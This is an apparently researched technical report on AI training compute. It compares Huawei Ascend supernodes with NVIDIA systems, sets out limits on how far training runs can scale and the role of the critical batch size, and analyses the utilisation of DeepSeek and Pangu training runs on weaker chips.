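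Huawei claims 8 exaFLOP/s for the whole system, which must be an FP8 figure. Huawei lists 0.49 petaFLOP/s per chip in BF16 for its cabinets, which puts the system's BF16 total at about 4 exaFLOP/s. That is 22 times the peak of an NVL72, from 114 times as many chips. About 1,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips would match the system's peak in BF16, and about 460 would match it in FP8.

Huawei showed the Atlas 950 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). Techzine dates the commercial rollout to the last quarter of the year. But in September, Huawei announced that Ascend 950 supernodes were already in commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). These could be smaller systems, since Huawei also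 offers versions with eight to 1,024 chips.

Huawei presented its next supernode at the same September event. It will reach the same 8 exaFLOP/s in FP8 with half as many chips, 4,096 Ascend 960s. Huawei plans the first version of that chip for early 2027. The supernode will also use near-package optics, which convert the electrical signal to light right beside the chip. With an ordinary optical module, which plugs into the edge of the circuit board, the signal has to cross the board first. Huawei claims that 5,500 of its near-package units replace 40,000 ordinary modules, save more than 550 kilowatts and raise the system's availability to 99.8%.

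The peak figures for both supernodes are consistent with their chip counts and Huawei's specifications for the chips. Huawei is the only source for the other claims. No independent tests have established how fast the links run when thousands of chips use them at once, whether the optics save as much power as Huawei claims, or how much of the peak a training run can use.

Several other Chinese companies have supernodes. *Supernodes hold promise to break China’s AI bottlenecks* (Cao, 2026) mentions Biren, a chip designer, and China Daily adds the server makers Lenovo and Sugon. Sugon's Dawning 8000 has 100,000 accelerator cards, but China Daily describes it as a supercluster, so it probably consists of many scale-up domains joined by a slower network. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, launched its own scale-up links in May 2026, and Alibaba Cloud co-leads a consortium that has published a two-tier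 design called UPN 512.

Chip counts are a poor way to compare these systems. Xu and colleagues suggest counting only as many chips as the network can connect while maintaining the bandwidth and delay a given model needs. Few suppliers have published enough information to calculate this number.

### Link speed per unit of compute

Faster chips need faster links, so the useful comparison is link speed divided by peak compute. The table shows this ratio for each chip, calculated from the figures given earlier. For the B200 in the NVL72, we assume the FP8 rate is twice the BF16 rate.

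| Chip | Largest scale-up domain | Scale-up link, one way (GB/s) | GB/s per TFLOP/s, BF16 | GB/s per TFLOP/s, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H800 | 8 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| NVIDIA B200 (NVL72) | 72 | 900 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 72 | 1,500 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Ascend 910C | 384 | 390 | 0.50 | no FP8 |
| Ascend 950DT, top version | 8,192 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.97 |
| Ascend 960DT, planned | 4,096 | 1,100 | about 1.1 | 0.55 |

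The 950DT has almost five times Rubin's link speed per unit of peak compute in BF16, and 11 times in FP8. This is mostly because its peak compute is so low. Its links are actually a third slower than Rubin's.

The ratio limits how many chips can share a layer, under the tensor parallelism condition given earlier. If the model in the last example has inner matrices 40,960 wide, a tensor group in BF16 could have about 74 of the 950DTs before communication took longer than arithmetic, but only 15 Rubins. The 74 Huawei chips would have a combined peak of 41 petaFLOP/s, compared with 60 for the 15 Rubins, so the Huawei group would process a layer more slowly despite its better ratio. The calculation assumes that the links run at their full rated speed, which they did not in Huawei's tests of CloudMatrix.

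### How much utilisation improves

To measure what a larger domain adds, an experiment should change only the domain's size and keep the chips the same. This is hard with real hardware because the chip and the domain size usually change together. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), for example, reports training on NVIDIA B300s in eight-chip domains and cautions against comparing its results directly with those from an NVL72.

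*Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy et al., 2025) compares domains of tightly linked GPUs of different sizes, for a model with 480 billion parameters and batches of 16 million tokens. With about 8,000 GPUs, larger domains hardly helped. With about 32,000, each GPU ran at 87% of the reference speed in domains of 32, and at 68% in domains of eight. These percentages are relative to a cluster of about 16,000 GPUs in domains of 32, so they are not MFU. The results probably come from the simulator that the team, which includes NVIDIA engineers, used for its main experiments.

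The wider domain therefore raised each GPU's speed by 28%. A wider domain helps because the batch stays the same size as the cluster grows. Suppose 32,768 chips train on 2,048 texts per step, and each copy of the model takes up 128 chips. That makes 256 copies with eight texts each. If tensor groups are limited to eight chips, each copy needs 16 pipeline stages. With one text per microbatch and the simplest schedule, the chips are then idle 65% of the time. Tensor groups of 32 need only four stages, which cuts the idle time to 27%. But each chip then has more than four times as much tensor traffic, because it works on four times as many layers. Without fast links among all 32 chips, that traffic would cancel the gain.

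A 28% gain is useful but small next to the seven-fold gap in BF16 between a 950DT and a Rubin. A Lenovo executive told China Daily that the company's own supernode is over 30% more efficient than ordinary servers, which is similar to Arfeen and colleagues' result. He did not explain how Lenovo measured this.

When many jobs share a domain, a larger one can also leave fewer chips idle. Zuo and colleagues simulated this using records of real jobs, each of which needed groups of chips within one supernode. When the groups averaged about ten chips, the scheduler could assign over 94% of the chips in a 384-chip supernode, but less than 91% in a 224-chip one. This matters more for a cloud provider than for a developer who uses the whole cluster for one training run.

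Using a large domain as one tensor group adds waiting time that faster links cannot remove. An all-reduce cannot finish until the slowest chip has contributed its values, and in a larger group the slowest chip tends to be further behind. In *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026) measured this wait on NVIDIA GPUs during about 300,000 exchanges. In an eight-GPU domain, waiting for the slowest GPU could take up nearly 40% of tensor-parallel communication time. The GPUs were identical and had equal work, but the same matrix multiplications took slightly longer on some than on others, and the slowest GPU changed from one exchange to the next.

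Devraj and colleagues then built a model of the delay and found that it grows at least logarithmically with the domain's size. In their simulations, going from 72 to 144 GPUs added enough communication time to cancel the savings from doubling each GPU's link speed. With total switch capacity fixed, the best design had up to 42% fewer GPUs, each with 1.7 times the bandwidth, than the design chosen using standard simulators.

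This result counts against using very wide tensor groups to make up for weaker chips, because it takes many weak chips to match the compute of a few strong ones, and every chip in the group has to wait for the slowest. The slowdown could differ in size on Ascend chips, since Devraj and colleagues tested only NVIDIA chips. Developers can limit it by dividing a large domain into smaller tensor groups and using the remaining links for expert or data parallelism.

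## At what size does adding more chips stop helping?

Adding chips to a training run leaves less work for each chip, but the data they exchange shrink more slowly. Past a certain size, each new chip therefore adds less than the one before, and past a much larger size, new chips add nothing. A developer with weaker chips needs more of them for the same run, so these limits could matter sooner.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated both limits in 2024. Testing them directly would take millions of chips, so they built a simulator that tries every way of splitting a model across a cluster and picks the fastest.

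### The limits of a three-month run

The simulator treats a model as a stack of matrix multiplications and trains it on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the best model for a given amount of compute. The resulting limits are optimistic because the simulator assumes that chips never fail and that every expert gets the same number of tokens.

To finish a larger run in three months, the developer needs a larger cluster. As the cluster grows, it eventually spends longer exchanging data than doing arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the limit at the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

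| Hardware | Dense models (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (NVIDIA, 2017) | 3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| A100 (2020) | 3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 |
| H100 (2022) | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| H100, all delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| H100, scale-up link speed between all chips | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| H100, both improvements | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |

The first three rows are for servers of eight chips joined by a slower network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the limit at about 10^30 FLOP with the fastest links between servers that NVIDIA offered at the time. Adding chips still helps beyond this kind of limit, but utilisation falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the cluster makes the run 59% to 68% faster.

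Latency, the delay that remains however small the task, sets a harder limit. The layers of a model have to run in order, and so do the steps of a training run. An A100 takes at least 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds to include the network. A model with 100 blocks of two multiplications each needs 200 in the forward pass and at least another 200 in sequence in the backward pass, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months leave time for about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, that is 8.8 × 10^15 tokens, enough for a model with 440 trillion parameters:

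6 × (4.4 × 10^14) × (8.8 × 10^15) ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP

Under these assumptions, no number of chips could finish a larger run in three months. Latency starts to reduce utilisation at about a ninth of that size, because a pipeline that keeps all its chips busy takes longer per step. Current models are far from this point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a typical multiplication in the training of Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, took about a millisecond, more than 200 times the minimum.

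Both limits grow with the square of the run's length, so a developer who trains for six months could do a run four times as large. They also grow with the square of the batch size, so they depend heavily on the assumed batch of 4 million tokens per step.

### The critical batch size

Larger batches give each chip more work between exchanges and reduce the number of steps. But once a batch is large enough to show clearly how the weights should change, more tokens add little. The critical batch size marks this point. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the cost of larger batches with a formula from earlier work:

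tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. The extra tokens waste compute but don't lower utilisation, because the chips are busy processing them. Suppose a developer replaces each chip with 3.2 weaker ones and makes the batch 3.2 times larger, so that each chip still processes as many tokens per step. If the old batch was a fifth of the critical size, the new one is 64% of it, and the run needs 37% more compute than before to produce an equally good model.

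The formula fits less well for very small batches, where it wrongly implies that a batch of one is the most efficient. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a three-term scaling law that avoids this problem. For large clusters, though, the main question is how fast the critical batch size grows.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows slowly, with the sixth root of training compute. They also tried a faster rule from DeepSeek, with an exponent of 0.33, which raised the limit for H100s from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, but they considered this rather optimistic. DeepSeek's rule also predicts a different quantity, the batch size that gives the best model for a fixed number of tokens.

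Later measurements fall between the two. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The critical batch size hardly changed when they enlarged the model without adding data, but it grew with the amount of data to the power of about 0.47. Bergsma and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.5 with a different training setup. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the data, so these results imply that the critical batch size grows with compute to the power of about 0.24.

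With this exponent, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives a limit of roughly 3 to 6 × 10^29 FLOP for the H100, more than ten times their main estimate. Neither of the later teams made this calculation, which extrapolates far beyond their data. For example, extending Zhang and colleagues' fit to 15 trillion tokens gives a batch of about 36 million tokens, which would require 20% more data, but their runs used tens of billions of tokens at most.

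Developers can also start training with small batches and enlarge them as the run goes on. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that the critical batch size grows during a run. Using this method, they trained a model with a billion parameters in 43% fewer steps than the original run, with slightly better results.

A different optimizer may also help. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) cites large-scale studies in which Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, stayed efficient as batches grew. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that models learned more with Muon than with Adam in the same number of steps, but cautions that the usual plots compare critical batch sizes poorly. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), training runs on 10.4 billion tokens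 reached almost the same loss with batches of 256,000 tokens as with 2 million. Zhang and colleagues' fit would put the threshold for that much data at about 1.2 million tokens, although they defined it differently.

Because the critical batch size depends on the number of training tokens, Bergsma and colleagues suggest training a smaller model on more tokens when speed matters. This would suit a cluster of many weak chips that relies on data parallelism. However, a smaller model has narrower layers, which tensor parallelism can split across fewer chips. When Bergsma and colleagues assumed that splitting the model took no time, large models trained on fewer tokens had the advantage.

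The limit is harder to predict for mixture-of-experts models. Dividing a batch among experts leaves each with fewer tokens, so in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula sparsity raises the limit only if the batch can grow faster than the square root of the number of experts. In their simulations, they assumed that it grows exactly that fast, but they admit there is little evidence for this. They also sent each token to only one expert per layer. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight, which adds heavy all-to-all traffic that the simulations leave out. The mixture-of-experts column in the table is therefore less reliable than the dense one.

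### What changes with weaker chips

The derivation below applies Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model to replacing strong chips with weaker ones, which their paper does not do.

A chip's share of a matrix multiplication is like a block whose three sides are the number of tokens and the two dimensions of its slice of the weights. The arithmetic is proportional to the block's volume, and the data the chip must move are proportional to its surface area. A cube has the smallest surface area for a given volume, so cubic blocks are best for very large clusters.

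Now replace each chip with k chips that are each k times slower, and keep the same batch and step time. Each block has 1/k of the old volume, so

link speed needed per chip = k^(−2/3) × the old speed

total traffic = k × k^(−2/3) = k^(1/3) × the old traffic

A Blackwell in an NVL72 is about 3.2 times as fast as an Ascend 910C in BF16. With k = 3.2, each weaker chip needs 0.46 times the Blackwell's link speed, and the whole cluster moves 1.47 times as much data. The same rule applies to memory bandwidth. The 910C has 0.43 times the Blackwell's scale-up link speed and 0.40 times its memory bandwidth, both slightly less than it needs.

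Total traffic rose by only 9% in the example with 4,000 weaker chips, where all the extra chips went to additional copies of the model. The 47% increase applies to clusters so large that the developer has to split the work along every dimension. If the developer uses some of the extra chips for pipeline parallelism, the increase is closer to 34%.

For a fixed batch size, depth and duration, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's equations also show how the bandwidth limit depends on the chip:

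largest efficient run ∝ (link speed)^4 × (memory bandwidth)^2 ÷ (peak compute)^4

A chip weak only in arithmetic therefore has a higher limit than a strong one. The H20, which kept its fast links and memory, would hardly ever be short of bandwidth. A chip weak only in its links has a much lower limit, since halving link speed cuts the limit by a factor of 16. The A100 has a slightly higher limit than the H100 in the table because it has a third of the H100's arithmetic speed but half its link speed between servers. The V100 has about an eighth of both, but its limit is much lower because it has only about a quarter of the H100's memory bandwidth.

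By the same formula, the 910C's limit is about 40% lower than the Blackwell's because its links are slower and it has less memory bandwidth. This difference is small compared with the model's uncertainty, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put at one or two orders of magnitude.

Larger scale-up domains matter more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treated each eight-chip server as one big chip. Treating an NVL72 rack the same way, with 100 gigabytes per second per chip leaving the rack, gives a limit of about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Latency also starts to reduce utilisation at that point. CloudMatrix 384 could match this limit with about 21 gigabytes per second per chip between domains, because 384 chips share the traffic. The full simulation would probably give lower limits for both systems, as it did for H100s with fast links everywhere.

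Switching to weaker chips does not by itself change the latency limit on run size. A chip that is k times slower but has 1/k of the work takes just as long for each multiplication, so both clusters reach the 9-microsecond minimum at the same run size. Weaker chips can't raise this limit, but they can lower it by adding delay. One extra microsecond per multiplication, for example from a second tier of switches, would lower it by about a fifth. The model also assumes that an all-reduce takes no longer in a large group than in a small one, which Devraj and colleagues' measurements contradict.

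### Measured returns

Experiments have only covered much smaller clusters. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024), Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on up to 2,048 H100s. They used fully sharded data parallelism and kept the work per chip constant. Beyond 128 chips, communication no longer fully overlapped with computation. Between 128 and 2,048 chips, throughput per chip fell by 37%, but power draw per chip fell only from 658 to 620 watts, so each token took about 50% more energy.

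Most of this loss came from how the work was split among the chips. Adding tensor parallelism at 2,048 chips raised throughput by 53% and power by only 30 watts per chip. That brought each chip back to within about 4% of its speed in the 128-chip cluster.

Adding chips reduced efficiency more when Fernandez and colleagues kept the total batch fixed. With 32 texts per step, utilisation fell from 40% on 16 chips to less than 15% on 256, even with the best split they could find, so 16 times as many chips made training less than six times as fast. This batch has only about 130,000 tokens, far fewer than a large run would use, but they saw the same pattern in larger tests with models of seven and 70 billion parameters. Going from 512 to 2,048 chips reduced utilisation by more than 30%, so four times as many chips gave less than 2.8 times the speed.

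Their comparison of chip generations is the closest thing to a test of the derivation above. On the same training job, A100s reached 60% utilisation and H100s 41%. The H100 has 3.2 times the A100's peak compute, the same ratio as between the Blackwell and the 910C, but it did only about 2.2 times as much useful work. The A100's higher utilisation is expected, because its scale-up links are two-thirds as fast as the H100's, well above the 0.46 the derivation requires. The 910C has no such margin, so its owner shouldn't count on a similar gain.

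Later studies suggest that real clusters can stop benefiting from more chips well before they reach the theoretical limits. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) describes training jobs that speed up over a small number of servers and then level off. It attributes many of these failures to the way the network is built and spreads its traffic, so links with a higher rated speed may not fix them. Giving each chip larger pieces of work, called microbatches, doesn't always help either. In *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025), larger microbatches generally improved training on AMD's MI250 chips but could slow it down on NVIDIA's H200s.

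### Distance from today's runs

In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that 10^28 FLOP was about 100 times the largest training run at the time. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, they expected developers to reach it in about three years. At that rate, the largest runs in late 2026 would use around 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for eight-chip H100 servers and less than a hundredth of the limit for systems with much faster links. Cost may limit training runs before bandwidth does. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP on H100s would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

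Developers with weaker chips would run out of chips before reaching the size at which adding more stops helping. At 40% utilisation and with no failures, a three-month run of 10^28 FLOP would take about 4 million Ascend 910Cs, more than twice the total Ascend output that Epoch AI expects for 2026.

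## What have training runs on weaker chips achieved?

Developers have trained competitive language models on weaker chips, but the runs they have described are much smaller than today's largest. The biggest, for Huawei's Pangu Ultra, took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly half a percent of the 2 × 10^27 FLOP that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's growth rate implies for the largest runs of late 2026.

The table lists the main runs and, for comparison, two on unrestricted chips, Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama 3.1. Values in the FLOP column are 6 × active parameters × tokens. Nearly every figure comes from the organisation that trained the model.

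| Run | Chips | Parameters (active) | Tokens | FLOP | Utilisation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 671B (37B) | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10^24 | 35% (calculated) | DeepSeek |
| Pangu Ultra, 2025 | 8,192 Ascend | 135B (all) | 13.2T | 1.1 × 10^25 | over 52% | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | about 6,000 Ascend 910B | 718B (39B) | 126B per day | 3 × 10^22 per day | 30.0% | Huawei |
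| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, post-training only, 2026 | at least 1,000 Ascend 910C | 1.6T (49B) | – | – | 34.2% | a team that includes Huawei |
| PaLM, 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 540B (all) | 0.78T | 2.5 × 10^24 | 46% | Google |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | up to 16,384 H100 | 405B (all) | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38–43% | Meta |

### DeepSeek-V3 on chips with slow links

DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, took 2.66 million H800-hours according to DeepSeek's technical report. On 2,048 chips, that is about 54 days. The run took

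6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

so each chip did about 343 teraFLOP of useful arithmetic per second, or 35% of its BF16 peak. DeepSeek's later paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives 39% because it also counts the arithmetic in the attention layers. Both figures flatter the run somewhat. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications in FP8, where the H800's peak is twice as high, and 343 teraFLOP/s is only 17% of that.

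The slow links between servers could have done far more damage. A formula in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on V3's successor, helps to explain how DeepSeek avoided this. When a token visits an expert, it passes through three matrix multiplications, which take 6 × h × d FLOP for a model of width h and an expert of inner width d. Sending the token to the expert in FP8 takes h bytes, and returning the result in BF16 takes 2h. The chip can therefore hide the traffic behind the experts' arithmetic as long as

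chip's FLOP/s ÷ link speed in bytes per second ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d

V3's experts have an inner width of 2,048, so each gigabyte per second of link speed can keep up with about 4.1 teraFLOP/s of expert computation. An H800 has 50 gigabytes per second between servers. If every token had traveled separately to eight experts on other servers, the links could have kept up with only about 205 teraFLOP/s. DeepSeek's router sent each token to at most four servers, which halved the worst-case traffic and doubled that limit to about 410 teraFLOP/s, above what the chips sustained. This calculation is rough because chips can also send traffic during other work, such as attention.

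V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, has experts with an inner width of 3,072, so it needs a third less link speed for the same arithmetic. For V4, DeepSeek dropped the limit on how many servers each token could be sent to and redesigned how the model is split among chips. By the same formula, the links of an Ascend 910C in a CloudMatrix 384 could hide V4-Pro's expert traffic even if the chip ran at 2,400 teraFLOP/s, three times its peak. The links would still be fast enough at the much lower speeds that Zuo and colleagues measured. DeepSeek's engineers make a similar point to chip designers, saying that once links are fast enough to hide the traffic, making them faster brings diminishing returns.

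### Huawei's dense model

Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model, on 8,192 Ascend chips. According to *Pangu Ultra* (2025), each server had eight chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each, and each chip had a 25-gigabyte-per-second link to other servers. The cluster had no supernode, so the run is better evidence about Huawei's chips and software than about its large scale-up domains.

The first version of the training system reached about 43% utilisation. Huawei's engineers had already fixed the largest problem by then, which was the pipeline bubble. They divided each copy of the model among 64 chips, with eight-way tensor parallelism in each of eight pipeline stages, and ran 128 copies. At 2,048 texts per step, each copy had only 16 texts to process. The formula for the bubble then gives

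7 ÷ (16 + 7) ≈ 30%

of the step as idle time. Interleaving, with six blocks of layers per stage, cut this to 7 ÷ (96 + 7), or 6.8%. A cluster of fewer, faster chips would have run fewer copies with more texts each, so its bubble would have been smaller to begin with. The bubble was partly a cost of using many chips, and software recovered most of it.

Further changes raised utilisation from 43% to over 52%, or about a fifth more useful work from the same chips. One change combined the multiplications and exchanges in tensor parallelism into a single program that overlaps them piece by piece. A second program, written for Ascend chips, handles attention. Each training sequence contained several unrelated documents, and the model must not compare tokens from different documents. Building a large table of allowed comparisons for each sequence takes time and memory, so the program works out the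 boundaries from a small template and the documents' lengths.

The engineers also merged many small operations, such as normalization and the accumulation of gradients. Each separate operation takes time to start and usually reads its inputs from memory and writes its results back. Merging several into one, called kernel fusion, avoids most of those trips. (A kernel is a program that runs on the accelerator.)

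In Huawei's own tests, the finished model beat Llama 3.1 on most of the harder benchmarks with about 29% of Llama's training compute. But before further tuning, it trailed DeepSeek-V3 on code and mathematics, although DeepSeek had used less than a third as much compute as Huawei. High utilisation is easier with a dense model because every token takes the same path and none has to be routed to separate experts. DeepSeek got more out of its compute at a lower utilisation because a mixture-of-experts model needs much less arithmetic per token. A developer with weaker chips may therefore do better with a mixture-of-experts model, even though it uses the chips less fully.

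### From 18.9% to 30.0%

Huawei's next large model, Pangu Ultra MoE, was of this kind. To find a design that suited their chips, the engineers first estimated the training speed of about 10,000 possible designs with a simulator, which they checked against real runs. It predicted 15.5 seconds for a training step that took 17.2 on about 6,000 chips, which was about 10% too low. The search favored a wide model with relatively few layers. According to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Ascend chips are fast at arithmetic relative to their link speed and memory bandwidth, and wider layers give them more arithmetic to do for each byte they move. In the simulations, a version with 61 layers trained almost 15% faster than one with 66.

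Utilisation rose from only 18.9% in the first training setup, on about 4,000 chips, to 30.0% in the final one, on about 6,000. Huawei published the cumulative gain after each of four groups of changes, and the table shows each group's contribution, calculated from those figures.

| Change | Utilisation afterwards | Gain from this change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% | – |
| Less recomputation, more use of the servers' main memory | 21.9% | 16% |
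| Overlapping communication with computation | 24.3% | 11% |
| Keeping the chips supplied with instructions | 28.2% | 16% |
| Kernel fusion | 30.0% | 6% |

The first group dealt with the chips' limited memory. In the backward pass, Huawei's engineers recomputed only the parts of each layer that take up a lot of memory but are quick to recompute, such as the keys and values used in attention. Some other activations would have been slow to recompute, so the engineers moved them to the server's main memory and fetched them back shortly before the chip needed them.

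The second group dealt with the links between chips. With ordinary expert parallelism, a chip sends a token across the slow network between servers once for each expert the token needs on another server. Huawei split this exchange into two steps. Chips in the same position on different servers first shared all their tokens, and then each server used its faster internal links to pass tokens to the chips that needed them. This sends some tokens to servers that don't need them, but it avoids sending a token to the same server several times over the slow network.

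The engineers then overlapped the passes of different microbatches, as DeepSeek had done with DualPipe. They built their schedule on interleaving to avoid the second copy of the parameters that DualPipe needs. Huawei reports that 95% of the communication for tensor, expert and pipeline parallelism overlapped with computation.

The third group concerned the host rather than the accelerators' own speed. The host is an ordinary processor in each server that sends the chips their next operation. When it falls behind, the chips sit idle, and in a large cluster a delay on one server holds up the others. Mixture-of-experts models make this worse because the host must wait for the router's decisions before setting up the exchange of tokens. The engineers removed some of these waiting points, tied processes to particular processor cores, and gave the chips a long multiplication to work on while the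 host prepared the next steps.

Another change balanced the load among chips. The software used experts' recent traffic to predict which would be busy, and moved experts between chips accordingly. Huawei credits this with a 10% relative gain in utilisation, but does not list it as a separate step in the breakdown.

The second group, the only one mainly about communication, added 11%, while the other three added 43% between them. Most of the gain on this cluster therefore came from better use of memory, the host and the chips themselves. This is consistent with Arfeen and colleagues, who found limited gains from wider scale-up domains.

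### Does the 30.0% add up?

Huawei also reported how fast the cluster trained: 1.46 million tokens per second. With 39 billion active parameters and 6,000 chips, that gives

6 × (39 × 10^9) × (1.46 × 10^6) ÷ 6,000 ≈ 57 teraFLOP/s per chip

If 57 teraFLOP/s is 30.0% of the chip's peak, the peak is 190 teraFLOP/s. Huawei sold the 910B in several versions, and commonly reported BF16 peaks for those with 64 gigabytes of memory range from roughly 300 to 400 teraFLOP/s. Against those peaks, utilisation would be 14% to 19%.

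Part of the difference probably comes from attention, which the formula leaves out. Huawei's step time, pipeline schedule and number of copies imply texts of about 4,100 tokens each. At that length, attention's comparison of every token with every other would add about a quarter to the arithmetic. Including it raises the calculated rate to about 72 teraFLOP/s and utilisation to 18–24%, still short of 30%.

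The relative improvement is more reliable. The first setup processed 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 chips, so throughput per chip rose by 60%, almost exactly matching the rise in reported utilisation. Huawei seems to have calculated both utilisation figures with the same method, but to have either counted more work per token or assumed a lower peak than the usual definition does. If it also used that method for Pangu Ultra, the 52% figure would be too high as well.

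A comparison with DeepSeek-V3 in tokens per second does not depend on the definition of utilisation. The two models have almost the same number of active parameters, and their clusters had about the same peak BF16 compute.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Pangu Ultra MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800 | about 6,000 Ascend 910B |
| Cluster's peak (BF16, dense) | 2.0 EFLOP/s | about 1.8–2.4 EFLOP/s |
| Tokens per second | 3.2 million | 1.46 million |
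| Useful arithmetic per chip | 343 TFLOP/s | 57 TFLOP/s |

This is close to a real-world version of the example with 4,000 weaker and 1,280 stronger chips, which assumed equal utilisation. Here the Ascend cluster had about as much peak compute as the H800 cluster but did only about half as much useful work. Each H800 did as much useful work as six Ascend chips, although its BF16 peak is only about 2.5 to 3.3 times as high.

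Part of the shortfall arises because DeepSeek used FP8, which runs multiplications at up to twice the BF16 rate and which these Ascend chips do not support. The rest reflects differences in software, memory and system design, and the published figures do not show how much each contributed. DeepSeek's rate is an average over the whole pre-training run, but Huawei's may be the speed of a well-tuned step, in which case the real gap was larger.

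### Training DeepSeek's models on Ascend chips

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to its reasoning model R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers on site. It went back to NVIDIA chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference (running finished models).

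Press accounts disagree about which chips trained the next major model, DeepSeek-V4, but its technical report suggests they were NVIDIA's. The training software builds on the system DeepSeek wrote for V3 and its H800s. To make the backward pass of attention reproducible, the engineers gave each "SM", NVIDIA's name for a processing block on its chips, its own memory buffer. Only training uses a backward pass, so this code was written for training on NVIDIA hardware. DeepSeek also tested its expert-parallelism program on both NVIDIA and Ascend chips, but the speedups it reports from those tests are for inference and for generating text during reinforcement learning.

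DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, almost three times as much as V3. There is little sign that it used Ascend chips for this run, which would have been one of the largest on them. Shen (2026) wrote in June, in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips.

A different group, including Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other research organisations, has since post-trained V4-Pro on Huawei's chips. Post-training teaches a pre-trained model to follow instructions or do particular tasks, usually with far less compute than pre-training. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported that the group used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs and updated all of the model's parameters. The chip count comes from a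 social media post by the Shenzhen government.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by the institute's training team, appears to describe the same project. The team raised utilisation from 11.7% with the existing open-source setup to 34.2%, so better software helped about as much as tripling the number of chips would have. The team then trained the model, V4-Pro, to turn business problems, such as scheduling and transport, into mathematical problems a computer can solve. Its average score on four tests of this skill rose from 70% to 77%.

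The system was a CloudMatrix 384. In measurements of the original setup, communication took up 52% of the chips' working time, but expert parallelism accounted for only 8% because of the system's fast links.

| Source of communication | Share of the chips' working time |
|---|---|
| Tensor and data parallelism | 25% |
| Pipeline parallelism | 19% |
| Expert parallelism | 8% |

The Shenzhen team credits the fast links for the small share of expert traffic, which is far below the 60% that NVIDIA's engineers saw in unoptimized training. Because this share was already small, the team decided against a newer form of DualPipe, a schedule whose main benefit is hiding expert traffic. DualPipe would also have needed more memory than the chips had. Each of a 910C's two dies has 64 gigabytes, and training already used up to 55.

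Limited memory caused much of the other communication. The original setup had to split each layer among four dies to make the model fit, which led to frequent all-reduces. The team instead split the attention layers between two dies and stopped splitting individual experts. It also kept the optimizer's data in the servers' main memory and loaded it in pieces, transferring one piece while the chips updated another. Interleaving reduced the waiting between pipeline stages.

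The chips also computed inefficiently. V4 uses sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. This saves arithmetic but requires the chip to collect scattered data. The backward pass of sparse attention took 17% of computing time, but the arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of that time. A training step involved more than 200,000 separate operations, and 58% of them lasted less than 20 microseconds, so the team used kernel fusion, as Huawei had.

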